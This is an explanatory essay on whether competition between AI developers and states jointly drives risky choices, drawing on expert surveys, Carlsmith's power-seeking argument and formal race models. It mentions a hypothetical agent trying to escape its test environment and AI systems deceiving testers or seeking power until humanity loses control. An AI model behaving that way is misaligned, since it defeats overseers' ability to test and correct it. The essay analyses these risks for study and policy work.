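# Competition between AI developers and between states as a common cause of risky choices

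## What does it mean for competition to be a common cause of several risky choices?

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, compete for customers, investment and staff. The governments of the United States and China also compete for any military and economic advantage AI may bring. Many researchers think this rivalry makes AI more dangerous than it needs to be. A developer in a hurry may give its systems more freedom to act, test them less, release them sooner and refuse to stop when something goes wrong. If the same pressure causes all four choices, they will tend to turn out badly together, and easing it could improve all of them at once. Ending the race would achieve much less if each choice has a separate cause.

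In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk, and "competitive dynamics" among developers and states was one of the five rated most severe. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance (95 percent interval 12.0 to 21.6) of leading to a catastrophe within five years if nobody added new safeguards. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical safeguards, the estimate for competition fell to between 5 and 10 percent. These are averaged opinions, though, and the definition the experts received already described competition as raising the risk of unsafe releases, so the survey measures how serious they think the problem is and can't establish that competition causes it.

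### Two races, and what makes a race intense

Competition is easier to see between companies than between states. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. Gan also reports that the standard objection to such a limit within the industry is that a lab that slows its research may lose its commercial lead to a rival that doesn't.

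The race between states is less clear-cut. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at most mental tasks. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite both statements in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. On that reading, the United States is partly racing against a rival that is not yet pursuing the same goal.

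The two races also intensify each other. Rendall and his co-authors quote the Trump administration's promise to remove regulatory barriers in order to win. Regulation is one thing that might stop companies from undercutting each other on safety, so a government that fears a foreign rival has a reason not to regulate the companies.

"Race intensity" means how strongly rivals press a developer or a state to move faster. It has several parts that can change separately.

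The number of rivals is one part of competition, but it is at best a rough guide to how hard each lab races. In Gan's model, each lab races harder as more labs join, provided the industry's total hazard for a given research effort stays the same. If each new lab adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down somewhat while the total risk still rises.

The pressure to take risks also depends on how close the rivals are. A rival two months behind puts more pressure on a competitor than one two years behind, and the pressure may be greatest on a competitor that is itself behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports in its title that falling behind led to unsafe choices, in a laboratory race where people chose between safe and unsafe development.

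Another factor is the prize, meaning how much more a racer gains by coming first than by coming second. The prize is small for a company that could come second and still sell a slightly worse product at a slightly lower price, but enormous for a state that believes the winner will dominate the world.

How much rivals know about each other's progress differs from the other parts of competition because it changes how strongly those parts act. A developer that cannot tell how far ahead its rival is may assume the worst. Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Gan's own model includes the opposite, idealised case, where every lab publishes its findings immediately, nobody can get ahead, and the labs slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. States have difficulty judging each other's progress because,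 as Rendall and colleagues note, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.

### The four choices, and how they could add up to a catastrophe

A hypothetical company that sells an AI agent for offices can illustrate these choices. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself.

- More autonomous agents: the company removes the step at which a person approves each payment before the agent makes it.
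- Thinner safety testing: it cuts its programme of safety tests from six weeks to two.
- Earlier deployment: it moves the launch from June to March because a rival has announced a product for April.
- Resistance to pausing: during testing the agent tries to get out of its closed test environment, and the company patches that one behavior and starts training the successor on schedule.

None of these is a disaster by itself. To see how they might combine into one, it helps to have an argument for catastrophe whose steps are explicit. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, supplies the best-known example. Writing at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he broke the argument into six premises about the world up to 2070 and put a probability on each, assuming that the premises before it hold:

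1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer real power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what holding power over people would allow them to do (65 percent).
2. People have strong incentives to build such systems (80 percent).
3. Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways proves much harder than building systems that will, but that look attractive enough to deploy (40 percent).
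4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 percent).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential (95 percent).

The product is about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10 percent.

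Carlsmith's premise 2 covers the choice to build more autonomous agents, and his reasons for it depend little on rivalry. He puts most weight on usefulness. Running a business or a research programme requires planning, so people will want machines that plan. A company could keep humans in charge of some steps, but as the machines get faster, he expects efficiency to push it toward automating those steps too. A company with no competitors would have much of the same incentive.

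Safety testing bears on premise 3 because part of Carlsmith's optimism rests on it. He expects ordinary tests to expose many problems before release, unless a system successfully deceives its testers. A developer that cuts testing weakens the grounds for that optimism. Carlsmith also lists bad competitive dynamics among the reasons people might knowingly deploy a system that could be dangerous. The technical half of the premise, how hard it is to control what an AI system aims at, has nothing to do with markets.

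Early deployment falls under premise 4, where competition becomes central to the argument. Carlsmith describes a loop in which one developer accepts more risk to gain or hold a position and its rivals respond by accepting more risk too, which puts still more pressure on the first. A cautious company may release a system that fails its own standards because it expects a competitor to release something worse.

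Resistance to pausing affects both premise 4 and premise 5. Carlsmith doubts premise 4 largely because of "warning shots", early cases in which a weak system misbehaves and gives people time to react. Warning shots help only if people do react, and he thinks it plausible that even when careful developers know that existing systems are prone to seek power, others will press on for profit or advantage and lead the careful ones to do the same. Premise 5 then depends on whether people correct the damage, and a safe method that costs more than a risky one puts whoever uses it at a disadvantage.

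Competition has little effect on premises 1 and 6. It may bring the technology in premise 1 sooner, but premise 6 is a value judgment that competition cannot change.

### Common cause, knock-on effect or coincidence

Suppose that developers who make one of these choices badly tend to make the others badly as well. Why would that be?

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the classic answer in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956 after his death. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets it out, two events A and B are positively correlated when they happen together more often than the product of their separate probabilities. Reichenbach's principle holds that in such a case either A causes B, or B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. A common cause C must meet four conditions:

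- P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
- P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)
- P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
- P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

The last two lines mean that C makes each event more likely. The first two mean that once we know whether C happened, A gives no further information about B. Reichenbach described this by saying that C "screens off" A from B.

His own example is a small theatre company whose leading man and leading lady often eat at the same restaurant. The restaurant serves tainted food with probability 0.1. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after eating tainted food and with probability 0.1 otherwise, so each is ill on 17 percent of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9 percent of nights, but the true figure is 7.3 percent. Neither actor infects the other; the difference comes from the tainted food they share. On a night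 when both are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is about 0.88, so somebody who blamed the restaurant every time would be wrong on roughly one such night in eight. Similarly, the pattern across many cases may point to competition, but when a particular developer makes all four choices badly in a single month, there may be some other explanation.

If competition is a common cause of risky choices in AI, it influences each choice separately. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe it in much this way in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They write that competitive pressure usually works through other mechanisms and may affect evaluation, access, safety margins, the timing of deployment and willingness to coordinate an intervention. They add that anyone who claims such an effect has to establish it in the specific setting.

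A common cause differs from a knock-on effect, in which one risky choice leads to another. Thin testing may lead to early release because the tests no longer delay the launch. Early release may then make a pause harder, since customers and revenue now depend on the product. Economists call choices complements when making one makes the others more attractive, and complements will cluster even in a company with no rivals.

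The effect of a policy depends on whether competition causes each of the risky choices or one of those choices causes the others. A fall in atmospheric pressure both lowers the mercury in a barometer and brings a storm, so tampering with the barometer can't prevent the storm. Similarly, if competition is the common cause, a law that forced longer tests would improve testing but leave decisions about autonomy and pausing roughly unchanged. The law would improve those decisions too if inadequate testing were causing them.

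Competition and risky choices could increase together by coincidence, a possibility that deserves more attention than it gets. There are only a handful of frontier developers and a few years of records, and over such a short period almost any two things that grow will appear to be related. For example, agents become more autonomous because models improve, and new rivals appear because the industry attracts money. Autonomy and the number of rivals could therefore rise together with no causal link between them.

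Two risky choices can also occur together because their definitions overlap, without any common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dartboard on which one region lies inside another, so that any dart that hits the inner region also hits the outer one. Thin testing and early release can overlap in the same way. If a company skips the last four weeks of tests and launches four weeks sooner, an observer who scores this as two bad choices has counted one decision twice. The two are separable in principle, since a company can test thinly and launch late, or hire more testers and launch early.

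Reichenbach's conditions also don't settle by themselves whether competition is a common cause. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns that some common causes fail to meet the conditions and that some things which meet them are not common causes. With two races, the conditions can fail because the choices may still move together when the rivalry between companies is held fixed, since the rivalry between states also affects them. Some correlation can also remain when a pressure that varies by degree is sorted only into "high" and "low".

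### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much a common cause can matter. Suppose race intensity is the only thing connecting the four choices, and it is either high or low, with probability 0.5 each. A developer makes each choice badly with probability 0.8 when race intensity is high and 0.3 when it is low.

Each choice then goes badly with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. An analyst who knew only this figure might multiply it by itself four times and conclude that all four go badly with probability 0.092. The correct calculation treats the two levels of intensity separately:

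0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.3⁴ = 0.5 × 0.4096 + 0.5 × 0.0081 = 0.209

That is more than double the analyst's answer, even though any two of the choices correlate at only 0.25, which most people would call weak.

The gap arises because each bad choice is also evidence of how intense the race is. The analyst gives the first choice a 0.55 probability of going badly. If it does, high intensity becomes more likely, and the probability that the next choice goes badly rises to 0.66. It rises to 0.74 after two bad choices and to 0.77 after three. The product of the four probabilities is 0.209, allowing for rounding. Carlsmith's method allows for this effect because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true. But he warns that people find it hard to imagine having learned that those premises are true, so they may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. In the invented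 example, that mistake would produce an estimate less than half the correct figure.

Now suppose competition is certain to be of low intensity. The probability that all four choices go badly is then 0.3⁴, or about 0.008. The probability that each choice goes badly has fallen only from 0.55 to 0.3, but the probability that all four do is about 26 times lower. This is why some hope that easing competition would reduce several risks at once.

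A common cause can raise or lower the risk of disaster. In the example, the expected number of bad choices is 2.2 with or without it, because expected values add up whether or not the parts depend on each other, as Sienicki and Sienicki note in their treatment of combined losses. But the common cause makes the bad choices more likely to occur together. The chance that none of the four goes badly is 0.12, against 0.04 if the choices were independent. So if a single bad choice were enough for disaster, the common cause would lower the risk from 0.96 to 0.88. It raises the risk only where several safeguards have to fail together, as in Carlsmith's argument and any layered defence.

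Two variations show how much rests on the assumptions.

| Case | Probability of a bad choice, high / low intensity | Multiplying the averages | All four bad | All four bad if intensity is low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong binding | 0.8 / 0.3 for all four | 0.092 | 0.209 | 0.008 |
| Weak binding | 0.6 / 0.5 for all four | 0.092 | 0.096 | 0.063 |
| One choice unaffected | 0.8 / 0.3 for three, 0.55 for the fourth | 0.092 | 0.148 | 0.015 |

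With weak binding, competition makes all four choices worse, and a careful study might well detect the effect, but it is fairly unimportant. The joint probability, 0.096, is barely above the simple product, and removing the pressure cuts it by only about a third. Some industries may be like this. Carlsmith gives the example of pharmaceuticals, where companies compete hard and gain from being first without an evident race to the bottom on safety, possibly because markets, regulators and liability law have set a high enough minimum standard.

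In the remaining case, one choice goes badly with probability 0.55 regardless of competition. Autonomy is the natural candidate, since much of the demand for agents comes from their usefulness. The joint probability falls to 0.148, still well above the product of the separate probabilities. Easing competition cuts it tenfold, to 0.015, even though developers still build risky agents more than half the time. Easing competition can therefore be worthwhile even if competition doesn't drive every choice. But this result would offer little reassurance to someone who thinks autonomy is the main danger.

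Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and the example is not evidence of how dangerous AI is. It also leaves out the effects of one choice on another. If thin testing led to early release even in a calm market, the probability of all four choices going badly there would be higher than 0.008, even with the probability for each choice still at 0.3. The example does show that the argument depends mostly on how strongly competition links the choices, which cannot be worked out from the average for each choice alone.

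### Three tests

Evidence about real developers can bear on the binding in three ways:

1. Do the choices move together, across developers or over time?
2. Do they move after competition changes?
3. Do they improve when competition eases?

Correlation between risky choices is the weakest evidence of a common cause, because knock-on effects, double counting and shared trends produce it too. It is also hard to detect. By the usual statistical standard, distinguishing a correlation of 0.25 from zero takes around sixty independent cases, though a correlation of that size is enough to double the joint probability in the example. There are far fewer than sixty frontier developers, and they are not independent, because they watch and imitate each other. Failing to find a correlation among them would therefore prove little.

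Timing helps more, because a cause has to come before its effects. If a rival suddenly catches up and a developer then shortens its tests and brings forward a scheduled launch, competition becomes a more likely explanation. Plans made before the rival caught up show what the developer would otherwise have done. But something else may have changed at the same time. A technical advance can both bring a new rival and make autonomous agents more useful, and a growing belief that AI will soon be immensely powerful could drive both the race and the risky choices.

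The most practical question is whether the choices improve when competition eases. It is also the hardest to check, because competition in AI has seldom eased. Evidence has to come from partial cases, such as a company that slows down by itself, an agreement among several companies, or a law that binds them all. Easing competition may not undo the harm, even if competition caused it. A company that broke up its testing team under pressure might not rebuild it when the pressure lifts, and customers who have grown used to autonomous agents will not give them up.

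## What do formal models of AI races predict?

A formal model of a race represents developers as players who each choose whatever gives them the highest payoff, given what the others choose. Its results follow from its assumptions, so they can't establish how dangerous AI is, but they can show how much a claim about racing depends on details that people seldom state. The main models differ on whether a race gets worse with more rivals, more information or more danger.

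### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model has five parts:

- Capability: each team draws a capability c at random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely.
- Safety: each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- Score: a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
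- Outcome: the winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- Payoffs: a team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

The variable e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, so enmity is this model's version of the prize. The variable µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score, which rarely changes who wins if µ is 10 but often does if µ is 0.5.

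Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own, and all of them choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se. The team gains ε × se/µ.
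2. If it was going to win anyway, its AI is now ε more likely to fail. The team loses ε × 1/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. More teams make the race more dangerous because they reduce the loss in step 2. Each team is less likely to win, so it is less likely to be harmed by its own lack of caution, while the gain from a small cut stays the same.

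If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', it chooses a safety level s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. Weak teams therefore skimp on safety, which strong teams mostly don't need to do.

If all teams have full information, the outcome depends only on the top two. Suppose the leader has safety level s and is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, and that is also its expected payoff from overtaking. Its expected payoff from staying behind is s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e and takes fewer precautions when its lead is narrower.

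With µ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every case in the table. More enmity and more information raise it in most cases and never lower it, and the effect of information surprised the authors. Outside the table, extra teams can lower the risk. When teams know only their own capability, only weak ones take risks, and the most capable of five is seldom weak. With µ = 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

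The information result also depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) point out in a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that in the original model the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. When they add luck, teams ease off if they learn they are far apart but still race if they learn they are close. The more luck matters, the more the easing off outweighs the racing, and public knowledge of capabilities often makes the race safer than private knowledge does.

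### Racing round by round

The teams in Armstrong's model choose once. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers race over many rounds, with a small benefit for each round and a large prize at the finish. A developer that ignores safety moves s times as fast (s is 1.5 in the main example, and is not the safety level s above). If it ignores safety throughout, it also has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Developers copy whichever strategy is doing better.

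When the finish is near, the prize far outweighs all other payoffs, and the two thresholds that Han and colleagues report can be derived with simple arithmetic. Two unsafe developers share the prize just as two safe ones do, but they reach it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. Safety is therefore better for the pair when s(1 − p) is below 1, which means p above 0.33 for s = 1.5.

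But an unsafe developer takes the whole prize when it competes against a safe one. If the rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, an unsafe developer wins three quarters of the prize on average and a safe developer wins a quarter. Safe behaviour then spreads only if s(1 − p) is below 1/3, which here means p must be above 0.78.

When the probability that unsafe development leads to disaster is between 0.33 and 0.78, both developers would be better off if both were safe, but both end up unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in this range. Above it, developers are careful anyway, and below it, racing unsafely is better for both. That last claim considers only the developers' welfare, because Han and colleagues average the benefits over the racers and leave out harm to the public.

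The length of the race matters as much as the risk. When p is 0.6 and the finish is far off, the earnings from the rounds outweigh the prize, and safe strategies become dominant.

### Racing at a loss

Racers may carry on even when they expect to lose by it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region". The full model concerns the timing of an irreversible investment, but the core of it fits in two lines. Let V be the value of deploying first, S the value of coming second, p the probability of a catastrophe, and D its cost to each player, whoever causes it:

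- Deploy first: (1 − p)V − pD
- Wait while the rival deploys: (1 − p)S − pD

The difference in expected value between deploying first and waiting is (1 − p)(V − S), which doesn't depend on D. Suppose V = 100, S = 0, p = 0.5 and D = 150. Deploying first has an expected value of −25, and waiting has −75. If D doubles to 300, the values fall to −100 and −150, so deploying first is still better by 50. A larger D therefore doesn't make players more likely to wait, and only widens the range of cases in which they deploy despite a negative expected value.

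D cancels only if the rival would deploy anyway, and just as dangerously. If waiting leads the rival to wait too, or gives someone time to make the system safer, D no longer cancels. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a different result in 2025. In their model, players chose before any race was under way, and restraint was stable once the expected harm exceeded the advantage of moving first.

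Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that firms can race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even when its expected value is negative. In their model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. With more firms, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number of firms, its expected value becomes negative. Dziuda explains why firms still race in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, she says, so it may as well try to win.

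Extra resources always speed up development, but their effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. In a market with fewer firms than that, extra resources can make the outcome safer, because firms have enough to pursue both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry less safe.

Adding rivals does not always make a race worse. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players push an unsafe activity towards an unknown threshold beyond which it threatens all of them. The danger appears as soon as there are two players, but adding more makes everyone less reckless.

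### Two firms that can watch each other

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety line rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the line. Above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes more likely the further the leader is from the line. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

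The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as costly as the rising rate does:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two level firms cannot keep pacing along the safety line.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both possible.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

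These results assume that firms respond only to the current state of the race and not to its history.

In one example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. For each unit of starting profit, two level firms earn 0.40 if they pace together and 0.345 if they race, so both would prefer to pace. But if a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival never slows, the leader earns 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced from the start. A firm can't get the better outcome by slowing down unless its rival slows too.

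More danger makes restraint easier in this model but makes no difference in Tan's. This is because the hazard here depends on the leader's capability, so a leader that slows down immediately reduces the danger, at least until the other firm catches up. In Tan's model, players gain no safety by waiting. Which result applies depends on how far behind the next developer is and whether it would release something just as dangerous once it caught up.

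In Armstrong's one-shot race, learning that a rival is close prompts a team to cut corners, but in Fudenberg and Koh's continuing race, the same knowledge can deter it from racing. Pacing lasts in their model because each firm would see a breach and start racing in response. In a variant, each new capability stays hidden until the firm deploys it after a fixed delay, so a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone notices. If the hazard is in the middle range and never climbs too high, pacing then survives only when the delay is short enough.

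### Three labs with numbers

Gan models a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose a constant share of their computing power for research that makes AI more capable. A larger share shortens the takeoff period and improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

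| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it creates, contest remains | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

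The 37-month figure follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates. The common rule is very strict, because a research share of 0.06 percent is close to a standstill. If the labs accept no more than a year's delay, most of the danger remains.

Gan separates the pressures by asking how large a cut in hazard a lab demands before it accepts one more month of delay. Under a common rule, the labs together demand 0.25 percent, because later profits are worth a little less than earlier ones. A racing lab demands about 8.3 percent:

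Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75 + 7.5

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The 0.75 is the sum of the same 0.25 for discounting and 0.50 for the hazard externality, which arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds. The contest for the prize accounts for the other 7.5.

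The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which of the two pressures is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two pressures multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard behaves as if every reward for speed were three times as large.

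These results are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they do. The model therefore takes the 18 months of racing as given and calculates the 69 months under a common rule. The large role of the contest also follows partly from these assumptions. The model does show that if racing is that dangerous, discounting and the hazard externality alone would not make labs go so fast.

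If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the gap between racing and a common rule is 21 percentage points rather than 69. The contest accounts for 69 percent of that gap if it is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second, an average of 44 percent. If the probability is below about 11.8 percent, labs in the model exceed the assumed speed even without a contest, because of discounting and the hazard externality. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. He argues that his figure should be higher because it is for a takeoff at full speed, but anyone who accepts the survey figures for that case has little reason to blame the contest.

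One lab slowing down alone reduces risk much less than a common rule would. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the labs would get if all three made the same cut. When one of three equal labs slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, but they speed up if it is worth less. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors reach a more hopeful result in their model, where a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down as well.

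Open source has a much larger effect in Gan's model, at least in the ideal case where every lab publishes immediately. The contest disappears, and each lab's research moves all the labs forward together. A lab that contributes a third of the progress gets a third of the time saved and adds a third of the hazard, so it faces the same tradeoff between the two as under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish, which the model leaves out.

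### Do the models predict that several choices worsen together?

Formal models of AI races mostly assume, rather than predict, that competition affects different risky choices together. Armstrong's teams have one number for safety, Han's developers choose between safe and unsafe, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose only a speed. A model with a single safety variable treats testing, autonomy, deployment and pausing as one choice, so they cannot vary separately. Bueno de Mesquita's firms choose both speed and safety, but from one pool of resources, so more of one generally means less of the other.

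Gan comes closest to separating how much safety research labs do from how fast they advance capabilities. In the basic model, every lab uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research. When Gan requires 25 percent, racing labs raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, all that remains. The risk falls only from 75.0 to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under coordination with the same safety share. More safety research makes speed less dangerous but doesn't reduce the reward for it, so the labs go faster and lose part of the safety gain.

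Economists have a general condition for when choices do worsen together. Donald Topkis worked out the mathematics in the 1970s, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts applied it to firms and to games around 1990. The field is called monotone comparative statics. Let x₁ to x₄ stand for how risky a developer makes each of the four choices, t for race intensity, and U for the developer's payoff. Two things must hold:

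1. The choices are complements. Making one riskier never reduces the gain from making another riskier: ∂²U/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair.
2. Competition never reduces the gain from making any of them riskier: ∂²U/∂xᵢ∂t ≥ 0 for every choice.

If the developer can also combine the choices freely, its best choices never become safer as the race intensifies. This may not hold if a fixed budget forces it to trade one choice off against another.

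The condition covers both a knock-on effect and a common cause. For example, if competition rewards only earlier deployment, and earlier deployment makes thin testing more attractive, testing gets worse too. If the choices don't affect each other, they still all worsen when competition rewards each one.

A hypothetical example shows how the prediction can fail. A company chooses between full and thin testing before release. It also chooses whether to launch to everyone at once or in stages, starting with a small group that it watches closely. In a calm market, thin testing is worth 1 to the company and launching to everyone at once is worth 3. In an intense race, they are worth 8 and 5, so competition raises the value of both risky choices.

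The company also pays for faults. Suppose that either full testing or a staged release catches most faults by itself. Expected faults cost 1 with both safeguards, 2 with either one, and 12 with neither. The risky choices are then substitutes, because each is much less attractive once the company has made the other. Alternatively, suppose that a staged release works well only after full testing has shown the company what to watch for. Faults might then cost 1 with both safeguards, 6 with either one and 7 with neither, which makes the risky choices complements. The company's payoffs are:

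| Testing and release | Substitutes, calm | Substitutes, intense | Complements, calm | Complements, intense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tests, staged | −1 | −1 | **−1** | −1 |
| Thin tests, staged | −1 | **6** | −5 | 2 |
| Full tests, everyone at once | **1** | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| Thin tests, everyone at once | −8 | 1 | −3 | **6** |

The bold figures mark the company's best options. When the safeguards are complements, the race makes the company drop both, and the expected cost of faults rises from 1 to 7. When they are substitutes, the company cuts its testing but switches to a safer, staged release, and the expected cost of faults stays at 2.

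The substitutes case assumes that the company bears the whole cost of its faults. If it bears only a third, like each of Gan's three labs, its best option in the intense race is to drop both safeguards, which gives a payoff of 9, compared with 7.3 for thin tests with a staged release. In the calm market it would still test fully. If others bear enough of the cost, a more intense race can therefore worsen both choices together, even when they are substitutes.

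*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can bring deployment forward when firms gain from moving first, but can also delay it when firms wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

Of the four choices, limited testing, earlier deployment and resistance to pausing look most like complements, since each can lead to the next. The relationship between autonomy and testing is less clear. A fault does more damage in an agent that acts without approval, so its developer has more reason to test it thoroughly, but this incentive is weaker if other people bear most of the damage.

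## Does competition lower quality and caution where it has been measured?

Researchers have studied competition for real rewards as well as building formal models. Competition appears to have lowered standards in protein research and car inspections, but it improved care in English hospitals. Its effect on AI depends on which of these cases AI development resembles.

### A laboratory race between two companies

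Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the round-by-round model described earlier, ran the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round both players chose Safe or Unsafe, then saw what the other had done. The rules were:

- Progress: Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
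- Round earnings: Unsafe paid 1.4 points more than Safe, whatever the rival did.
- Length: the race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round.
- Prize: whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2. Tied players got 50 each.
- Setback: a player who won or tied could lose everything. The chance rose with the player's share of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

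The researchers publicly registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected the group facing a maximum risk of 90 percent to choose Safe more often than the group facing 60 percent. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time.

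The figure was 64 percent in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later. But South Africans made up 69 percent of that group and only 23 percent of the 60 percent group, and the difference in play between the groups is not statistically significant once the analysis controls for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

The rules may explain why a 90 percent risk didn't frighten people more. Suppose a race lasts the average nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also plays Safe throughout ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent group, that player's risk of a setback is only 10 percent, so the expected earnings are about 99 points. The game rewards being slightly less safe than the rival, which takes little risk if the rival is careful.

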